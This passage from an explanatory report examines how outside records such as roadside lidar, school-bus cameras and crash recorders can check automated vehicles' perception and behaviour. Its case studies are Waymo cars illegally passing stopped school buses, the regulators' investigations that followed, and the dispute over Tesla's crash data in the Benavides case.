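where each ε is the difference in one quantity, such as position or speed, and each w is the weight given to it. Including speed stops a moving car from matching the parked car it is passing. It doesn't help much with people standing together. If two pedestrians stand a metre apart and the vehicle lists one person between them, the matching will name one of the two as missed, perhaps the wrong one.

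Each matched pair gives a position error directly. Speed error is harder to measure because many outside sensors calculate speed from successive positions. If each position has an independent error of 0.10 metres, two positions a tenth of a second apart give a speed error of about 1.4 m/s. Two positions a second apart reduce it to 0.14 m/s, but averaging over a second makes it harder to tell when a car began to brake. For class errors, testers already know the true class of any object they attached a receiver to, but a roadside lidar needs its own classifier or a person to check the class.

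### An error budget

Suppose a vehicle reports the position of a car moving at 15 m/s (34 mph), and the outside record places that car somewhere else. Before blaming the vehicle, the testers have to add up the errors they already expect:

- Clock error: 20 milliseconds at 15 m/s is 0.30 metres.
- Reference error: 0.10 metres.
- The vehicle's normal measurement error: 0.20 metres.

If these are independent standard deviations, they combine as

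√(0.30² + 0.10² + 0.20²) = √0.14 ≈ 0.37 metres

Three standard deviations come to about 1.1 metres, so a smaller disagreement proves little.

Clock error contributes most to the limit. A perfect reference would lower the limit only to 1.08 metres, while clocks that agree to within a millisecond would lower it to about 0.67 metres. Clock error affects the measured position only along the direction of travel, so a sideways disagreement of 0.8 metres is suspicious even with the poor clock, while the same disagreement lengthways is not.

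Taking more readings doesn't remove a clock error that lasts for the whole drive, but the error does leave a recognizable pattern. If parked cars all appear in the right place and every moving car appears too far forward, by an amount that increases with its speed, the clock is probably the cause.

Checking for missed objects requires much less precision. If the outside record shows a person in the lane and the vehicle lists nothing within five metres of that person, an error of half a metre in the record makes no difference. The testers do need to know that the person was really there and that the vehicle's sensors had a clear view.

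### Tests in Arizona and Michigan

*Infrastructure-Based LiDAR Monitoring for Assessing Automated Driving Safety* (Srinivasan, Mahartayasa and colleagues, 2022) describes monitoring an intersection in Anthem, Arizona, with three lidars. The software grouped nearby laser points into boxes, one per vehicle, and tracked the boxes over time with two filters. The researchers compared the results with data from a satellite receiver on a test vehicle and with drone video. The lidar and satellite positions differed by an average of 10 cm along 170 metres of road.

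That is within the 0.10 metres allowed in the error budget, at least for a single test car. But an average can hide a few large errors, and it doesn't show how well the lidars would work with a cyclist behind a van.

Das, Rath and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Infrastructure- and Onboard Vehicle-Based Sensor Systems*, compared roadside lidar with lidar on the test vehicles at the same test site. They used satellite data as the reference for speed and drone tracking as the reference for safety measures such as following distance. When the two lidars disagreed, the team could use these references to tell which was wrong. The team recorded 26 scenarios, but the comparison covers only those in which one car follows another. Turning and crossing traffic would have been a harder test because vehicles hide one another more often.

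The University of Michigan's tests show how much commercial roadside systems vary. Zhang and colleagues ran the tests at Mcity, the university's closed test town, using two automated vehicles and a pedestrian, all carrying RTK receivers. System A used lidar, and Systems B and C used fisheye cameras. The table gives the daytime averages.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay (milliseconds) | 48 | 145 | 1,715 |
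| Vehicles missed (%) | 2.1 | 41.4 | 33.8 |
| False vehicle detections (%) | 0.0 | 34.8 | 16.9 |
| Pedestrians missed (%) | 0.0 | 5.4 | 20.8 |
| False pedestrian detections (%) | 7.8 | 6.6 | 8.1 |

The camera systems had mostly detected the cars but put them in the wrong place, rather than overlooking two in five. When the team relaxed the 1.5-metre limit on position error, the error rates of all three systems fell towards a lower level. System B's delay also varied, with a standard deviation of about 106 milliseconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 1.6 metres in that time, which is more than the permitted error. The variation mattered little for the pedestrian, who moved slowly.

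System C's delay would be too long for warning a car, which travels 26 metres in that time at 15 m/s. The delay is harmless to an investigator working afterwards, provided that someone has measured it and it stays constant.

Even System A was less accurate than the Arizona lidars. Its position error averaged about 0.45 metres over the 13 daytime vehicle trials. Using that instead of 0.10 in the error budget raises the limit from 1.1 to about 1.7 metres. The "night" trials took place at 6 p.m. in mid-October, before sunset in Michigan, so they are weak evidence about darkness. The paper doesn't name the products because of confidentiality agreements, so a road authority can't use it to identify System C and avoid buying it.

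Cameras along a whole freeway give similar results. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) compared its camera tracks with hand-labelled ones and found that 84% of positions were within 3 feet (0.9 metres) and 36% within 1 foot. At least 97% of the labelled vehicles matched a track. In one of the two test scenes, though, 24% of the tracks matched no labelled vehicle. Anyone using such a record to claim that a car missed another vehicle would first have to rule out that the other vehicle's track was one of these unmatched ones.

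Some reference records lack even that comparison. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) assessed 8,242 vehicle tracks from one drone flight by checking that the tracks were unbroken and that position and speed agreed. These checks are useful, but they would miss an error that placed every car a metre too far north, just as a test for smooth movement misses a constant offset in a V2X sender's reported position.

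### An intersection in New York

Shang and Li (2026), in *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections*, tried the method on ordinary city traffic, with no test vehicles. They mounted one lidar above an intersection near the City College of New York and trained a detector on 8,000 hand-labelled frames. The software tracked every road user and searched the tracks for near misses, which people then reviewed.

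Over the first 2,000 frames, the tracker found 99% of the labelled road users, and 69% of its boxes were correct. Over the first 4,000 frames, these figures fell to 87% and 57%. The detector was also much better on cars than on pedestrians, who are smaller and harder to locate.

The reviewers made 26 decisions about candidate near misses. They confirmed one, called another borderline and deferred a third until the geometry improved. The first ten candidates included no real near misses, and the main problem was broken tracks. The software changed after each round, so one in 26 isn't the final version's success rate. Even so, the software later reported 604 near misses in 16,000 frames, which at ten frames a second is less than half an hour of traffic, or about one near miss every three seconds. Shang and Li treat the total only as a sign that conflicts recur, since nobody reviewed those events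 one by one.

Their formulas probably explain part of the excess. The software treats each road user as a circle large enough to contain its bounding box, so the circles of two long trucks side by side in separate lanes overlap. One pair of trucks in their results has a separation of minus 4 metres. Their time-to-collision formula gives the time until two centres are closest, even if the road users will pass well apart. A car and a bicycle that never came within 5.8 metres of each other were given a time to collision of 0.46 seconds.

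The confirmed near miss involved a truck and a bicycle. The software timed their closest approach to within 0.2 seconds of the human labels, but it measured the gap as 0.20 metres, compared with 0.81 metres in the labels. If the truck had been automated and its log had recorded a gap of 0.8 metres, the unreviewed lidar record would have contradicted a correct log.

### Checking behaviour and checking perception

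None of the New York measurements would show what an automated truck had perceived. An outsider needs the truck's object list for that. *Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment* (2022) sorts safety measures by how much of the automated driving system's data they require. Collisions, traffic violations, speed and time to collision require none. Rates of missed and false detections and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position require extensive access.

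| Question | Outside record alone | With the vehicle's object list |
|---|---|---|
| Did it speed, run a red light or follow too closely? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the position it broadcast correct? | Yes, if someone recorded the message | Yes |
| Did it detect the pedestrian? | Only a guess from its movement | Yes |
| Did it classify the pedestrian correctly? | No | Yes |
| Did it plan badly despite a correct list? | No | Only with the predicted paths and the plan as well |

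A roadside lidar in Tempe could have recorded the woman crossing and the Uber car failing to slow down. It couldn't have shown whether the car had failed to detect her, predicted that she would stay still, or delayed braking for one second, because the car would have moved the same way in each case. Without a signal from the car, an outside sensor also can't show whether the automated driving system or a human was driving.

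For many purposes behaviour is enough. The cameras on school buses, for instance, need no object list to record a car passing a stopped bus. But some judgements of behaviour depend on facts about the vehicle that an observer has to assume. One common measure is the minimum safe distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at a, and then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at B. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 26 metres for a response time of half a second and about 38 metres for one second. Whether an automated car following at 30 metres is safe therefore depends on its response time, which the manufacturer knows but an outside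 observer doesn't.

The choice of measure can matter just as much. In the New York near miss, the time to collision fell to 0.62 seconds when Shang and Li counted movement in every direction. When they counted only movement along the truck's path, it never fell much below 3.1 seconds. They conclude that the truck had enough room to brake and that the danger came from the bicycle moving sideways into its path. An auditor who used only the 0.62-second figure might have blamed the truck.

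Testers can also use the object list to work out which perception errors matter. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception* describes a proposal that applies the same driving rules to the vehicle's list and the reference list, and calculates which actions would be safe if each list were true. An error counts against the vehicle if it makes an unsafe action appear safe. Misplacing a pedestrian at the kerb by a metre may change whether the vehicle should brake, while the same error for a parked car behind the vehicle may change nothing.

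The vehicle's list of detected objects normally comes from the operator, which could alter it before handing it over. Where vehicles broadcast their detected objects, a roadside unit could store those messages with its own lidar record, and the operator couldn't edit them later. An evaluator could then check the position and class of each object in the messages. It is harder to check whether the vehicle failed to detect an object, because a vehicle following the European standard leaves some detected objects out of its messages.

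### Blind spots and shared weaknesses

An outside sensor has blind spots too. A bus that stops beside a lidar pole can hide a whole crosswalk, which is one reason to use several units, as in Arizona. A lidar also gets fewer points from an object that is farther away. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a benchmark for roadside lidar, describes how detection depends on the lidar's configuration and the object's type and distance. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 7 cm apart at 20 metres and 35 cm apart at 100 metres. A pedestrian half a metre wide then gets seven columns of points at 20 metres and one or two at 100 metres.

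Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, compare the main types of sensor. Darkness and glare degrade camera tracks, and heavy rain, fog and snow shorten lidar's range. Drones fly for short periods and perform poorly in wind. Salah and colleagues also warn that a system with good detection scores can still lose track of two road users as they negotiate who goes first, which is when an auditor most needs the record. They count lidar's inability to record faces and number plates as a privacy advantage, but an auditor who wants to know which company's car ran a red light would need a camera as well.

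Bad weather can also make the vehicle's lidar and the roadside lidar fail together, since thick fog may blind both. Comparisons collected mostly on clear days would make the vehicle's perception look better than it is.

Tall buildings or a forged signal can mislead both the reference receiver and the car's own receiver. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) discusses a subtler shared error in a proposal to locate vehicles in tunnels with cameras and a fibre-optic cable that senses vibration. If camera observations help match each part of the cable to the road above it, a camera error also makes the cable's positions wrong. The two sources then agree on a wrong position, so the paper calls for a separate reference to expose such errors.

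The same paper warns against judging a system by its average position error. Suppose two cars travel side by side and the tracker swaps their identities. Every position still matches a real car and the average error stays small, but when one car brakes, the record attributes the braking to the other.

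## School-bus cameras and the Waymo fleet

School-bus cameras in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo robotaxis driving past buses that had stopped for children, before and after Waymo said it had updated the software.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a hinged stop sign on the driver's side of the bus. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and citations for illegal passing began soon afterwards.

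### How the violations came to light

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation on 17 October, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA had learned of this from the media, and its summary listed no reports from the manufacturer. Since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

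The Atlanta incident prompted Austin's school district to search its own footage. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's assistant police chief says that no bus driver had reported a Waymo car. But the videos showed violations going back to the first week of classes in August, weeks before anyone looked for them.

By 20 November the district had documented 19 violations. Carrier Management (2025) quotes a letter of that date in which the district's lawyer described one of them to Waymo. A student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus.

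### Why the cars moved off

Waymo gave its explanation in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer describes a defect. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. Its software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car yielding to a stopped school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The system then "reasoned that it should proceed", in Waymo's words, and the car moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

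If this is right, the car had recognized the bus and had initially obeyed the law. A monitor that compared the camera's object list with the lidar's would have detected no problem, because the error was in a prediction and in the ranking of two rules. To remedy this, Waymo changed the ranking so that staying stopped for a bus with active signals takes priority over making way for another vehicle.

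Some of the footage fits this explanation. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* describes videos in which Waymo cars slow down or stop for a bus and then keep driving. But Austin's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that other cars did not stop at all.

The dates don't fit Waymo's account well either. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which most of its cars received in mid-September. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May, which suggests some came before that release. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November. Not every violation leads to a citation, but the violations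 probably had more than one cause.

Waymo pointed out that there had been no collisions, and that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That lowers the risk, but a bus can hide a child until she steps into the road. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo, quoted in Blad's article, said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. No school bus appears to have been involved, but the collision shows that a car's detection system can work as intended and the car can still be unable to stop in time.

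### Violations after the update

On 5 November 2025, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that software updates were in place. The recall report shows that the rollout only began that day and finished on 17 November. The district counted five violations between Waymo's letter and the district's reply of 20 November. Some or all of these may have involved cars still running the old software. The footage doesn't show which version a car was running, so only Waymo could determine that.

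The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to suspend service. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service when there is proof that its cars are breaking the law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

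Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December and filed it five days later. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned them all and had already updated them, so the recall led to no further work on the cars. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo says it believes the November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

The slow rollout can't explain violations after 17 November. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for four hours of tests with two Waymo cars. Hafezizadeh says two or three more violations followed. On 19 December, a bus camera recorded a Waymo car moving through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to the bus.

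CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations since the update, alongside Waymo's claim of "material improvement". The district counted 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Its total reached 24 by mid-January. The five new violations came over eight weeks, or about one a week if three of those weeks were holidays. The rate may have fallen, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance.

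### A wrong answer from Michigan

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented violation, which happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, a road with two through-lanes each way and no median. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

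The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the reply came. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The remedy described in the recall report could not have prevented this violation by itself. It keeps a car stationary for a school bus with active signals, but the agent had just told the car that this was not one. The question also suggests that the car's software was uncertain about what its sensors had detected, which is a different problem from judging that the car was in the way. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo had met the district the month before to collect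 data on "various light patterns and conditions". Collecting that data would make sense if recognizing the signals was part of the problem.

### What a remote assistant can verify

A remote assistant sees only what the vehicle transmits. She can recognize a school bus that the software has mistaken for a delivery truck, but she can't see a stop arm that the cameras missed. She also works on the operator's behalf, so her answer isn't independent evidence of what was on the road.

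The NTSB has not explained why the agent in Novi answered "No". Flashing lights are easy to miss in a still image. If a strobe is lit for a tenth of each second, about nine stills in ten will show it dark. A few seconds of smooth video would avoid that problem, and even a still can show an extended stop arm, which doesn't flash. The agent may also have had a poor or delayed picture, or made a mistake.

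To tell these possibilities apart, investigators need the timestamped images as they appeared on the agent's screen. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, had already requested all video of remote assistance in each incident, and the criteria the car or the remote assistant uses to decide that the car may continue.

Remote assistance is supposed to be advice, but on East Oltorf Street an agent's one-word answer was apparently enough to release the car. A safer design would keep the car stopped after a "yes". After a "no", the car would proceed only if its own sensors showed no flashing lights or extended arm; otherwise, a second agent would have to look. Cars would then sometimes wait beside a parked, empty bus, but that seems a minor drawback.

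Even a low error rate can cause regular violations across a fleet. Suppose Waymo's cars queried agents on 200 buses with active signals each week, and the agents wrongly answered "No" for 1% of them. Cars that acted on those answers would commit two violations a week, more than Austin recorded on average.

Remote assistance can also become overloaded. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some Waymo cars asked for confirmation before crossing junctions where the traffic lights were dark. According to a filing with the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, requests rose far above the usual volume at about 5 p.m. and agents took longer to reply. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, and Lung and Carlson report that the waiting cars blocked other traffic. Waiting is right beside a school bus, but school buses all run at about the same hours, so questions about them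 probably arrive in clusters too, and an agent with a long queue has less time to look at each picture.

### Are Waymo's cars better than human drivers?

On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB announced its investigation, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He said the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week. He also said the district had reduced violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year.

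Human drivers commit nearly all of the violations. The district told School Transportation News that it used to see 10,000 to 12,000 a year and now sees a little over 7,000. At the current rate, all drivers together would have committed about 3,500 violations from August to mid-January, which is about half a school year. Waymo's 24 are about 0.7% of that.

Whether 0.7% is good or bad depends on how often Waymo's cars had the chance to pass a stopped bus. If they made up 0.7% of the vehicles with that chance, their violation rate was average. If they made up 2%, it was about a third of the average, and at 0.2%, it was more than three times the average.

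A fair comparison therefore requires knowing how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in Austin, and how many times other vehicles did. Waymo should be able to work out its own figure, and NHTSA asked for it vehicle by vehicle in its letter of 3 December, but the public may never see the answer. In the separate Santa Monica investigation, NHTSA asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone, and the public copy of Waymo's reply shows no answer to that question.

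The figure for human drivers is harder to get, because stop-arm cameras capture the vehicles that fail to stop. The district could estimate it by also counting the vehicles that stopped in full recordings from a sample of buses, if it keeps them. It should leave out drivers stuck behind another stopped car, since they had no chance to break the law. The comparison should also cover the same streets and hours for both groups, and separate cars that pass just as the arm swings out from those that pass while a child is in the road.

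In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that one of Waymo's statements implies its cars outperform humans around school buses without really claiming it. Peña does claim it, but gives no rate for either Waymo's cars or human drivers. Waymo has also said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, but that figure doesn't show how often its cars stop for school buses.

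Tickets also affect human drivers and a fleet differently. Hafezizadeh attributes the fall in violations to fewer repeat offenders, so many drivers apparently learn from a ticket. A ticket to one Waymo car does not change how it drives until the company updates the software, but an update that works can correct the whole fleet within days.

### Whether the remedy worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, 17 November 2025. NHTSA uses a recall query to request answers, and it has not concluded that the remedy failed.

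Even if most of the incidents happened after the remedy date, their rate could have fallen sharply. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the remedy could be as long as a year. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the following twelve, most would have come after the remedy, but the rate would have fallen from 5 a month to 1.25.

The published counts can't settle the matter. Austin had recorded most of its 24 violations by 20 November 2025, so NHTSA's count must either include incidents missing from the district's January total or omit some that are in it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's document, reports that NHTSA listed eight Austin citations and marked both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. Press reports of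 the query still gave 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta, although the districts had reported 24 and nine by January.

Waymo replied, in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If correct, this is encouraging, because Austin has cameras on every bus. But someone must also review the footage and issue the citation, and part of that period was summer holidays. In a city without bus cameras, a lack of citations would mean very little, since even in Austin the drivers had reported nothing. The Austin district could check the claim against its own footage. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* adds that Waymo will answer NHTSA's questions and wants to discuss further how recalls should work for software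 that changes over time.

Like other outside records, the footage can't show why the later violations happened. A car may have calculated that it was in the way or failed to detect the flashing lights, or a remote agent may have given it a wrong answer. To find out which, investigators need the software version, the object list, the planned path and the remote-assistance record, all of which Waymo holds. NHTSA requested this material in December 2025. The NTSB is also investigating, with Waymo and the school district as parties. CBS News expected that investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so the NTSB may report on the probable cause in early 2027.

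## Crash recorders and vehicle logs

In Austin, investigators could ask a company that was still operating for data from undamaged cars. After a serious crash, the car may be burnt or crushed, and its stored data may be the only detailed record of how it was moving. Regulations set the contents of two recorders, the event data recorder (EDR) and the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Manufacturers decide what else to log, and usually only those larger logs show what the vehicle perceived.

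The best-documented disputes over such logs involve Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Both are Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which leave the human responsible for driving, but their logs raise the same problems as an automated driving system's logs.

### The event data recorder

US rules don't require a car to have an EDR, but they specify what one must record. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *49 C.F.R. § 563.7* includes:

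- the car's change of speed during the crash, 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second
- the indicated speed, the throttle or accelerator position and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the last five seconds
- whether the driver had fastened the seat belt, and when the front airbags deployed
- the number of impacts, and whether the recording is complete.

Five-second crash records sample speed twice a second, so a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres between samples. NHTSA (2024) extended the required pre-crash record to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, which shortens that gap to 2 metres. A carmakers' association, an SAE committee and the manufacturer FCA US petitioned against the rule, and NHTSA proposed delaying it from September 2027. Under the schedule in TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, 25% of vehicles built from September 2028 must comply, and all vehicles built from September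 2031. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Delays Event Data Recorder Mandate Until 2031* (2026) adds that smaller manufacturers have until 2032 or 2033. Investigators will therefore still be using five-second records for many years.

An EDR saves its data only when triggered, which under the US standard means a speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or the firing of an airbag. Suppose a 1,900 kg car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 64 km/h (40 mph) and the two then move at the same speed. The car slows by 64 × 70 / 1,970 ≈ 2.3 km/h, well below the 8 km/h threshold. A crash that kills a pedestrian may therefore leave no EDR record, unless the manufacturer has chosen a more sensitive trigger.

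### The log of who was driving

UN Regulation No. 160 sets a similar list for EDRs in the countries that apply it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires a DSSAD. The DSSAD must log each takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, detected collision and serious failure, as well as each time the system switches on or off. Each entry gives the event, the reason for it, the date and the time.

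The recorded time need only be accurate to one second, in which a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres. That is accurate enough to settle most disputes about who was driving, but perhaps not if the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact. If several entries have the same time, the regulation requires the record to show their order.

| | EDR | DSSAD | Manufacturer's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Speed, pedals, belts, airbags, force of the crash | System on or off, takeover requests, emergencies, failures | Manufacturer's choice; may include video, detected objects and planned path |
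| Period | Five seconds before the crash, rising to 20 in new US cars | Until newer entries overwrite the oldest; 2,500 entries cover about six months | Manufacturer's choice |
| How outsiders read it | With a tool that US rules require to be on sale | Through a standard interface | Usually only with the manufacturer's help |

In the United States, EDR data belongs to the car's owner. Other people, even if they are able to read it, generally have the right to do so only with the owner's consent, under a court order or for a federal safety investigation.

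Neither regulated recorder has to store images, a list of detected objects, confidence scores or a planned path. In the Tempe crash, the two recorders together could have shown that the system was on and the car wasn't braking, but not how the software had classified the woman.

### Intact logs and accurate logs

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, much like the commitments in Hermes' Seal. An investigator who records it when copying a log can later show that the copy is unaltered. But a checksum can't reveal changes made before it was calculated. To detect those, the vehicle would have to sign the log while writing it, or send the checksum to an outside body straight after the crash.

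Investigators also need a chain of custody, a record of who held each device, when, and what they did with it. Switching a computer on can damage the evidence, because the computer may write new data or update its software as it starts. Deleting a file usually removes only the reference to it and marks its space as free, so the contents survive until something overwrites them. Forensic engineers therefore make a bit-for-bit copy of the whole memory, including the space marked as free, and work from the copy.

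None of this ensures that the log is accurate. A car often calculates its speed from how fast its wheels turn. If the wheels spin on gravel, the log may record 50 mph when the car is moving at 40, and the checksum will show only that the recorded figure hasn't changed. If the software never detects an object, the object list looks the same as if the object hadn't been there. Stored video or raw sensor data is more useful than the list because it would let an investigator find the missing object, although the Tempe footage was a poor guide to what a person could have seen.

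### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he looked away from the road to find a phone he had dropped. The car drove through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

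The car's Autopilot computer packed its crash data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sent it to the company. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* lists video, messages from the car's internal network and EDR data among the contents. Tesla can use a snapshot to make an "augmented video", which is the camera footage with the system's detections and plans added.

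*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, puts the crash at 9:14 p.m. Tesla's servers confirmed that they had received the crash data, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. The server log cited by Electrek records that the data was stored at 18:16 California time, or 9:16 p.m. in Florida, two minutes after the crash.

The police did not get the snapshot. Corporal David Riso, who investigated the death for the Florida Highway Patrol, testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, and that the lawyer said no and dictated what to write in a letter instead. According to Electrek, Tesla responded with call logs and the owner's manual, but no data from the Autopilot computer.

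In June 2019, Riso took the Autopilot computer and the car's media unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him a thumb drive with some data on it and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

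Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued, and from May 2023 they asked Tesla for the crash data. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes Tesla's account of its search. The company normally indexes a snapshot by the Autopilot computer's identity number, and the files inside it by a trip number. It found neither entry, but it found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot, and in May 2024 it told the court it had nothing more to hand over.

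A failed search of an index is weak evidence that a file doesn't exist, since a file can arrive without being indexed properly. The plaintiffs couldn't search Tesla's servers themselves, so their remaining chance of finding the file was the computer from the car, which the Highway Patrol had kept for five years and released to them in August 2024.

Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who had long studied Tesla computers and was advising the plaintiffs, objected that this could destroy the data. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for accessing the data without switching the computer on. In October he opened a forensic copy of the memory. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

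Joel Smith, a lawyer for Tesla, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. The plaintiffs' lawyers and Electrek think Tesla hid the data on purpose. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but that there was not enough evidence of intent. She refused to rule against Tesla on the alleged defect without a trial, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data.

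It is less clear what happened to Tesla's own copy. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Electrek reported that Tesla produced an untouched file in May 2025, after the plaintiffs subpoenaed its server logs and as a sanctions hearing approached. That date conflicts with Bloom's April order, which had already decided on sanctions and recorded that the plaintiffs had all the data they had requested.

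Whichever explanation is right, the plaintiffs had been preparing for trial without the snapshot. An outsider is missing the same evidence whether a company hides a log or negligently loses track of it.

### What the snapshot showed

The augmented video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres). It also showed the car planning a path through the parked vehicle. So the software had detected the danger but then failed to respond to it.

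At 62 mph, or 27.7 metres per second, those distances correspond to 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. If the car could brake at 7 m/s², it needed 27.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 55 metres to stop. Automatic braking at the first of those detections would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 mph. With only a warning at that moment, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would still have hit the vehicle at about 56 mph.

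The plaintiffs also claimed that the logs would prove radar had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away. A warning at that distance could have prevented the crash. The driver would have covered 42 metres while reacting, leaving 65 metres to stop.

Smith argued that the video proved McGee had plenty of time to react. But the time he had depends on when an attentive driver could have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road, which may have been well before the software detected the vehicle.

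The two sides also emphasised different alerts. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, including one that the cruise control would not brake because McGee's foot was on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer, Alan Moore, found no "Take Over Immediately" alert and found map data marking the area as restricted for automatic steering. Both accounts can be true, because the car had repeatedly warned McGee about his driving but not that the road was about to end.

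An EDR would have contained McGee's speed and pedal positions, but not the detections, the planned path or the map entry. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says that he had repeatedly triggered Autopilot's warnings for inattention. A five-second record also can't show a pattern that builds up over many drives.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, of which $200 million was punitive. Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, partly because of the time spent on the data dispute. It pointed out that three witnesses had testified only about that dispute and that the judge had found no cover-up. She had also ruled that the handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but only after the jury had heard the evidence. One of the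 plaintiffs' experts then told the press that the cover-up was the reason for those damages.

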